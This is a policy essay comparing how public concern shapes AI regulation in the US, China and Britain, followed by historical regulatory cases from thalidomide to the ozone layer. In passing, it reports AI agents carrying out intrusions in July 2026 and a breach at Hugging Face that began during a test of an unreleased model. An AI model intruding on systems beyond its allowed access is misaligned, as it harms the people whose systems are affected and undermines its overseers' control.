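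The vote shows that senators did not want voters to see them remove state protections without replacing them. It does not show that 99 senators wanted AI regulation, because they could leave state laws in place without agreeing on any federal rule. Nor does it show that ordinary voters forced the result, since 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the moratorium. These officials may have been conveying their voters' concerns, but they were also defending their own powers.

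House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, seeking to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected, even though congressional leaders settle much of that bill's text in private, which should have been ideal for quiet politics. The vote in July had probably made preemption too well known to pass unnoticed.

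Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order of 11 December that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration had to persuade judges. It joined a challenge to Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the act before any court ruled.

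Political pressure worked faster in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop Fiefia from winning a Republican primary four months later, when he defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

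The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, frontier developers would accept federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Within two weeks, 203 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze, which they expected companies to use in court against a wide range of state laws. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

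The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly than earlier proposals. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Roll Call reported that the preemption would last three years, but the summary from Trahan's office gives no time limit. If the summary is complete, the preemption would be permanent.

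Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal bill was stricter than these laws in some respects, since it provided for daily fines and allowed a model to be suspended. State legislators who opposed the clause therefore had less reason to worry about losing their existing laws than about losing the freedom to pass stronger ones later.

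On 19 November Trahan published an outline that removed much of this objection. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Trahan had not released the full text.

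The rewrite turns the federal law from a ceiling into a floor. A developer that meets the federal standard could still face stricter state rules, so the industry would lose the main thing it stood to gain from the trade. The midterms help explain Trahan's confidence. From January, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Obernolte, though they will still need Republican votes in the Senate. The election therefore made supporters of strict rules less willing to accept the July compromise, and may have made a law in 2026 less likely.

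### Whether Congress is right to wait

The case that Congress is thwarting a majority rests on the lack of a vote, not on the idea that legislators should obey polls. Large majorities in both parties want more regulation, and members of both parties have drafted bills. The ten House members who wrote to their leaders in September pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). When leaders keep frontier bills off the floor, voters cannot find out where their representatives stand or hold them responsible. Delay also leaves the decision to companies. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies approaching the biggest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their value.

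Defenders of delay can reply that the public has not chosen any of these bills. A general wish for more regulation does not settle the choice among yearly audits, a shutdown power and an intelligence agency's approval before release, which would have very different costs. Legislators are supposed to make that choice with more information than survey respondents have.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows why haste can be a mistake. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the breach.

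Industry's best argument for a national rule is that fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on that assumption. The argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because only three states have frontier laws, their texts are very similar, and the companies they cover can afford lawyers.

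These are good reasons to amend a bill, and some are reasons to prefer one national law, but they are weaker reasons to have none. Vague preferences are a reason to hold public hearings on what each option would cost. Uncertainty about the risks is a poor argument against mandatory incident reports, which would supply some of the missing evidence. It is a much better argument against letting an official suspend a model, because a mistaken suspension could badly damage a company.

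## How public concern reaches policy in China and Britain

If veto points were the main reason Congress has passed no frontier AI law, governments with fewer of them should act on public concern more readily. The executive controls the agenda in both China and Britain, although only British ministers face competitive elections. Since 2021 China has issued several sets of binding AI rules, some within months of a public controversy. In Britain, Labour promised binding rules on the most powerful models before winning 411 of 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, but by September 2026 it had introduced no bill to create them.

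### How China makes an AI rule

Chinese ministries can issue binding regulations without a vote in the national legislature, and most of China's AI rules take this form. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that belongs to both the government and the Communist Party, does most of the writing. Its main job has always been to control online content.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found little sign that Xi Jinping dictates China's AI rules, though outsiders often assume he does. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a new product or business model creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities then determine how officials understand it and which remedies they rule out. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies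 argue about the remaining remedies, and ministries turn some of these into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

In a second study, Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, reconstructs the drafting process:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus takes charge and consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. Some of them write parts of the text.
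2. The bureau sends its draft to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from companies, experts and citizens.
4. It revises the draft and sends it round the ministries again.
5. It publishes the final version, often with other ministries as co-signatories. Some of them add clauses of their own.

In China, ordinary citizens get a formal say only after experts and officials have settled most of a regulation's text. Companies can take part much earlier. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used the new term in its 2022 rules and adopted a definition as broad as Tencent's, so the rules covered far more than the face-swapping that had first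 worried officials.

The Party's own concerns usually come first. The CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online, grew out of the Party's anger at Toutiao, a news app that used software rather than editors to select stories. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects that needed regulation, and the CAC published drafts on both within 14 months.

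### When online anger changes a rule

One clause in the 2021 rules has a different origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such short deadlines that couriers ran red lights, and some died. The article spread rapidly, and state media joined in criticising the companies. The CAC's draft of August 2021 required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Advisers who had helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the public anger had led to the clause. The CAC did not usually deal with labour rights, so it is less likely that the agency had planned the clause anyway. This evidence is close to the "smoking gun" that process tracing looks for, and few American or European cases have evidence as strong.

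Research on other subjects also suggests that Chinese officials respond to complaints. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu used the websites of 2,103 county governments to ask for help with welfare payments. About a third replied. The researchers had randomly varied the wording, and counties were considerably more likely to reply if the writer hinted at collective protest or at complaining to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal Party member made no difference. This is strong evidence that pressure affects how local officials treat individual requests, but answering a request takes much less effort than regulating an industry.

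It is harder to tell how far public anger influences national policy, because the government also controls which anger the public sees. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Suppose 100 complaints about AI begin to spread, and censors remove the 40 that could lead to protests. If the government acts on 15 of the remaining 60, an outside observer would see a response to 25 per cent of complaints, when the true figure is 15 per cent.

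The couriers' case shows this selection. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, and its story suited a campaign against large technology companies that Xi was beginning at the time. But police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes. Sheehan argues that the CAC is sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. The anger probably did lead to the clause, but only because it was directed at companies and the Party was willing to hear it. The resulting rules likewise protect citizens from companies but not from the state.

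### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The deep synthesis rules already covered software that writes text, but the CAC signed them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials soon decided the rules were inadequate. Sun and Zeng record in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the CAC published a draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and gave the public until 10 May to comment. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. Sheehan calls it "significantly less restrictive" than the draft.

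| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal company use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
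| If a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct it promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | The same |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No separate fines. Existing laws apply. |

No developer could have met the draft's standard of accuracy, because language models sometimes invent facts. The CAC relaxed the requirements that would have been hardest for companies to meet and kept the one that mattered most to the Party. Public criticism of the draft by industry and legal experts may have contributed to the changes. But Sheehan notes that economic and technological developments were also changing how the government weighed political control against AI development, so it might have softened the rules anyway.

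Unlike the couriers' clause, neither version responded to a public demand for protection. Public excitement about chatbots seems to have affected the timing, while experts, companies and officials determined the content. The rules were also stricter in practice than in the final text. The CAC already required companies to file information about their algorithms in a registry, and it began to withhold acceptance until it was satisfied that a chatbot was safe. A draft technical standard from October 2023 required acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of sensitive prompts, including political ones.

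### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

Public worry is easier to see behind the rules on AI companions. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that a government-linked research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and over 20 per cent said they wanted to talk only to AI. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* records that the CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July.

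China's rules for virtual companions apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to ordinary customer service and study tools. Providers must detect signs of distress or dependence, step in during a crisis and remind users to take a break after two hours. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* adds that a provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches such a service or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), but regulators can also close a service, according to *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that draws on a Bloomberg report.

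Xinhua is the state news agency, so its account of the reasons for the rules is the government's own. Foreign examples could also have influenced the rules. California's companion chatbot law, which includes a similar break reminder, came eleven weeks before the Chinese draft, and Chinese regulators often study American rules. Unlike in the couriers' case, no adviser has publicly described how the CAC chose its clauses.

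The Chinese public was also divided. Some parents were relieved, as Just Security reports, but many heavy users objected to the restrictions. Before the rules took effect, large platforms including Doubao and Qwen announced they would suspend their AI agent features. If the CAC was responding to public opinion, it was responding to worried parents rather than the heaviest users.

### Safety in Party documents, and the missing AI law

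Safety language entered Chinese policy years before the alarm over AI in 2023. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", although the Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure" and can refer to political stability. An expert committee under the science ministry wrote in 2021 that humans should keep control of AI. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi told other Party leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks.

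The later statements may partly reflect warnings from Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had co-written a 2023 paper on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yao had unusually good access to China's leaders, so this would be elite influence. There is no comparable evidence of public pressure about catastrophic risk.

These statements have not produced a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one, and observers expected a draft by late 2024. Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only "further research". In May the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year was a comprehensive AI law,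 according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

On 4 November, the business news outlet Caixin reported that officials had again promised to speed up AI legislation and that China still had no national AI law (*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Two days later, the standing committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed laws on corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

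A general law would have to settle questions that narrow rules can avoid, such as which ministry is in charge and how much to restrict an industry that China wants to lead the world. That probably explains much of the delay. The CAC's ability to regulate new products quickly also makes a general law less urgent.

### Britain's unfulfilled promise

The British government followed up on its manifesto promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws. The government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion piece by a supporter of AI legislation, says that neither a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 nor a later consultation ever appeared.

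The British government originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit models to the AI Security Institute for testing. Ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a June 2025 report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then planned a broader bill that would include copyright. This tied rules for a few frontier developers to the government's dispute with musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney over the use of their work to train AI.

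Britain's institute also still needed the companies' goodwill to test their models, and for a time the Trump administration blocked foreign testers' access. A minister might reasonably have feared that a legal duty would damage the relationship. But dependence on American technology does not rule out a law, since the EU has imposed binding duties on the same American companies. The EU has more bargaining power than Britain because its market is much larger, and the British government was also more anxious to attract AI investment.

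Public support was high. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88 per cent of Britons said government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, though the question, like most of its kind, mentioned no cost. But ministers had little reason to expect that breaking this promise would lose them votes. Nobody in Parliament could make them keep it either, because their majority, which was large enough to pass a bill easily, also allowed them to ignore members who wanted one.

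### What followed the summer's incidents

The intrusions by AI agents in July 2026 changed what British ministers said more than what they did. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain could regulate if voluntary testing no longer gave enough protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. As of September, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, had still not announced a frontier AI bill. The government also rejected proposals for a legal "kill switch", as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports.

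A Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the text, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). As in the American states, advocates had a draft ready when events drew attention to the subject. But the bill had no government support, and bills from individual members rarely become law. Its first debate was due on 13 November, and lawyers expected it to go little further.

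On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would take the more practical step of amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. If she is right, the amendments would not keep the manifesto promise even if passed. They could still pass sooner than a new bill because Britain, like the EU in 2023, had a suitable bill under way when concern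 rose.

### Four routes compared

| System | Who can start a rule | Who can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The CAC or another ministry, within Party priorities | Party leaders, or ministries whose agreement the CAC needs | Human-like AI rules: 200 days from draft to taking effect |
| Britain | Ministers. Other members can introduce bills, but few pass. | Ministers, by giving it no time. The Lords can delay most bills by about a year. | Frontier AI bill: promised in June 2024, not introduced by September 2026 |
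| US Congress | Any member | Committee chairs, party leaders, 41 senators or the president | FRONTIER Act: introduced in July 2026, still in committee in early December |
| EU | Only the Commission | The Parliament, or enough national governments | AI Act: 39 months from proposal to entering into force |

China's speed is less remarkable than it looks in the table, because the CAC's rules are more like an American agency's regulations than an act of Congress. The EU's AI Act is better compared with China's general AI law, which had not passed 41 months after the State Council announced it. China acts faster when one agency can deal with a narrow problem than when many ministries have to agree.

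Congress is the easiest of the four places to introduce a bill but one of the hardest to pass one. Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had not split it up. Starting is harder in the EU because the Commission has to make the first proposal, but the Parliament and national governments can then add to the text, as they did with the rules for general-purpose models.

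Fewer veto points therefore make policy depend more on what a few people want, rather than making a government more responsive to public concern. Chinese citizens can sometimes change a rule if their complaint suits the Party, but unlike British voters, they cannot remove the officials who ignore them. Britain's next general election is due by August 2029, and AI will be one of many issues on which voters judge the government.

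## Earlier cases in which public alarm led to technology regulation

Historians know more about how governments came to regulate drugs, nuclear reactors and gene-splicing than they yet know about AI policy, because archives have opened and many participants have given their accounts. Five cases often serve as examples of public alarm leading to regulation: thalidomide, recombinant DNA, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, and the ozone layer. Popular accounts of each describe a scare followed by a rule, and leave out what officials and companies were already doing.

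### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in the late 1950s. Doctors in dozens of countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, often missing or shortened limbs. Few of the victims were American. A 1938 law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly sent back the American licensee's application because its evidence was thin.

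Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. In 1961 he introduced a bill to increase price competition and make companies prove that their drugs worked. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it. In *Allied Against Reform*, the historian Tobbell describes the bill as "all but dead" before the thalidomide news reached the United States. Morton Mintz, then a *Washington Post* reporter, recalls in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents gutted it in a secret meeting in the early summer of 1962.

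The first reports of the birth defects did not revive the bill. German sales stopped in November 1961, and the following spring Helen Taussig, a Johns Hopkins cardiologist, described the deformities to Congress. FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a few American news stories followed and then the subject faded. Kefauver's staff then passed Kelsey's story to the *Post*, which ran Mintz's article on 15 July. Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed that the licensee had given American doctors 2.5 million tablets as a supposed trial. Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that both chambers passed the bill unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article and eleven months after German sales stopped.

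That reversal is hard to explain without thalidomide. The sponsor, the industry and the agency were the same in October as in June. The publicity had changed, but it came from a politician who already had a bill and needed to give others a reason to vote for it.

The thalidomide disaster explains the law's timing better than its content. The law required companies to show by controlled trials that a drug was effective, and the FDA had to approve it before sale. But thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the older safety rule had already kept it off the American market. The demand for proof of effectiveness came from Kefauver's hearings, where a former drug executive had testified that some products did not work. Other clauses addressed the scandal directly, since about ten of the 17 affected American babies had been exposed through the licensee's trial. These clauses required patients'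 consent to experimental drugs and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

Kefauver mainly wanted to lower prices, but his pricing clauses were left out of the final law. Mintz thinks the industry objected far more to these clauses than to the safety ones, and Tobbell finds that the industry's pricing and profits were unchanged afterwards. The law slowed the arrival of new drugs. According to Tantibanchachai, approvals averaged 46.2 a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the following decade, though some of the drop may have come from keeping out ineffective drugs, as Congress intended.

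### Gene-splicing: guidelines, a city ordinance and no federal statute

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions graded by risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology, issued guidelines along those lines in June 1976. The main sanction was the loss of a grant. The guidelines covered scientists with federal money but not industry, as The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) noted.

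The public became involved when Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier gene-splicing experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the guidelines came out. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) preserves a recording in which he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations. The next month, before an overflowing chamber, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council later extended it. The moratorium applied only to experiments in the two highest containment classes, according to *Current Opinion* in Science for the People, a magazine of radical scientists, and other gene-splicing continued.

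The council also appointed a citizens' board with no research scientists on it. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council agreed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed at the same meeting. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever funded them. The ordinance passed less than eight months after the hearing. Local alarm had led the city to make expert advice legally binding, with most of it unchanged.

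Congress did not follow with a federal law, although in March 1977 people on both sides thought one was inevitable and argued only about its terms. Members introduced 16 bills over a few years and passed none of them. One dispute was over who would set the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a 1978 House bill as a compromise between members' differing views and the wishes of Harvard, which wanted federal control of the standards largely because of its friction with the city of Cambridge.

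Biologists also lobbied against strict bills, new experiments suggested that the hazards were smaller than they had feared, and no accident happened. Any of these could have been enough to prevent a statute. The guidelines may have mattered too, since legislators could tell worried constituents that somebody was already overseeing the research. The case does not support the idea that a warning from scientists, even one that frightens the public, naturally leads to a statute.

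### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The plant released a little radiation, and well over 100,000 people left the area, but researchers have not confirmed any deaths from the radiation. Many writers date the end of American reactor building to that week.

American reactor orders began to decline before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates had made large plants a poor investment, and the time needed to build one had risen from about seven years to twelve. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between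 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The other 60 per cent came after it, so the accident may well have made the decline worse.

Public concern may still have mattered. *Time* blamed the longer construction times on safety and environmental worries, which opponents had been raising for most of the decade. If *Time* was right, years of organised opposition hurt nuclear power's finances more than the events of a single week did.

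The Three Mile Island accident's effect on safety rules is much clearer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had legal power over every plant, so it could act without waiting for Congress. It issued no new operating licences for almost a year. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, it made workable emergency plans for the surrounding area a condition of running a reactor. The ten-mile planning zone in that rule came from a report that NRC and environmental officials had published in December 1978, three months before the accident. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter inspections and new training standards for operators in the years up to 1985. In The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner at the time of the accident, divides the history of nuclear regulation into before and after it,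 a division the record supports.

### GM crops and a blocking minority

No single event caused the alarm over GM food in Europe. In March 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. American GM soya began arriving that autumn. Nobody had shown that it harmed anyone, but many Europeans no longer trusted officials who told them what was safe to eat. By 1999, large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

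A 1990 EU directive already required approval before any GM crop could go on the market. In early 1998 the Commission proposed a stricter version. Approvals stopped that year, and in June 1999 France, Greece, Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new ones until better rules were in place. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result "a de facto moratorium, though legally speaking, we can't call it that", according to The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods*.

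The voting rules explain how five governments out of 15 could do this. The Council then had 87 votes, weighted roughly by population, and an approval needed 62. Any group with 26 votes could therefore block it, and the five had 30:

10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30

A veto point, a stage at which a decision can be blocked, usually protects an industry from new rules. In Europe, however, genetically modified crops needed approval before sale, so a veto point kept them off the market. Public alarm had to influence only a minority of governments to block approval. In the United States, regulators had already cleared the crops, so opponents would have needed a majority to stop them.

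The EU adopted the revised directive in March 2001 and applied it from October 2002. It required fuller risk assessment, monitoring after sale and public registers of where GM crops grew. But a report in Just Food shows that the moratorium continued because several governments also wanted rules on labelling and tracing ingredients through the food chain. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that it ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved a type of sweetcorn after national governments had failed to reach a decision. Apparently, the Commission could have forced a decision sooner but preferred not to.

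Public alarm affected research as well as regulation. *Putting GM trials back on the table* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reports that EU research projects on GM organisms fell by about 80 per cent between 1998 and 2003, and cites the moratorium as one of the main reasons. National bans outlasted the moratorium. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, the Council refused in June 2005 to lift bans on products that the Commission had approved.

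### The ozone layer, in two steps

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

Shoppers and companies acted before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. Emissions from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). This 41 per cent drop came before any national ban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" sprays in March 1978, 45 months after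 the theory appeared, but exempted medical inhalers and some industrial sprays. Many manufacturers had already switched to other gases or to pumps, so the order mainly confirmed a change that was well under way.

The EPA expected to decide the following year whether refrigerants needed controls too, but the effort stalled. When the agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, helped to organise a lobby against them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think the lobby was hardly needed, because public interest had waned once CFCs disappeared from sprays, their most visible use. Official estimates of the likely ozone loss also fell, from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation.

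In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. They did not yet know the cause, but the hole frightened people in a way that a declining trend had not. DuPont endorsed limits on world CFC production in September 1986. A year later the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998, as EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records. Revisions in 1990 set a complete phase-out by 2000.

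DuPont needed regulation to create a market for CFC substitutes, which are often credited with making the Montreal Protocol possible. According to Dialogue Earth, the company had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It then dropped the research because nobody would pay for a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal. By the 1980s CFCs earned little, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a tiny part of what they were buying. For example, if a hypothetical $600 refrigerator held $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, or 1.5 per cent.

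DuPont's executives later said that they followed the science when they decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, and that nobody mentioned money during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had made its real choice in 1986, before the evidence linking CFCs to the ozone hole was firm. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the political scientist Pielke argues that technology made political action possible and that political action also advanced the technology. The dates fit his view better than the view that one simply led to the other.

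### What the five have in common

The table treats the two ozone decisions separately, because the conditions had changed between them. Several entries are judgements.

| Case | Visible victims | Ready proposal | Divided industry | Substitutes | Existing regulator | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes, a stalled bill | No | Yes, other sedatives | Yes | Federal statute |
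| Recombinant DNA, 1976–77 | No | Yes, the scientists' own rules | Scientists were divided | No | Only for federally funded work | Local ordinances |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Evacuees, but no confirmed deaths | In part | No | Yes, mainly coal | Yes | Stricter agency rules |
| GM crops, 1999 | No | Yes, a revised directive | Yes, retailers against seed companies | Yes, ordinary crops | Yes | Blocked approvals, then an EU directive |
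| CFC sprays, 1978 | No | Yes, state and federal bills | Yes, spray makers against CFC producers | Yes, in use | Yes | Federal ban |
| All CFCs, 1987 | No | Yes, the EPA's 1980 plan | Yes, DuPont moved first | Known but not on sale | Yes | Treaty |

Visible victims are less necessary than the thalidomide case suggests. Only that case had victims whom everyone could see and whose injuries had an undisputed cause, yet governments made binding rules in the others too. In every case, at least part of a proposal was ready. Only recombinant DNA lacked an agency with power over the whole industry, and it is also the only case in which national government made no binding rule. This suggests that having such an agency may help, which makes practical sense because an agency that already licenses a product can tighten the license terms without a new vote in the legislature.

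However, the table has only six rows, while five features that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, so many explanations will fit it. Comparisons within a single case are more reliable. Kefauver's bill failed in June 1962 and succeeded in October, and little except publicity had changed in between. Comparing the EPA's failure on refrigerants in 1980 with the treaty of 1987 is less reliable, because the ozone hole, DuPont's change of position and a more willing head of the EPA all arrived within about two years.

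### The alarms that nobody remembers

All five cases are famous partly because they led to regulation. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin open *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) by noting that scholars now widely accept that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. American drug law seems to fit this pattern perfectly. Tobbell cites the 1906 food and drug act, which followed exposés of the food industry; the 1938 act, which followed 107 deaths from a medicine made with a poisonous solvent; and the 1962 amendments.

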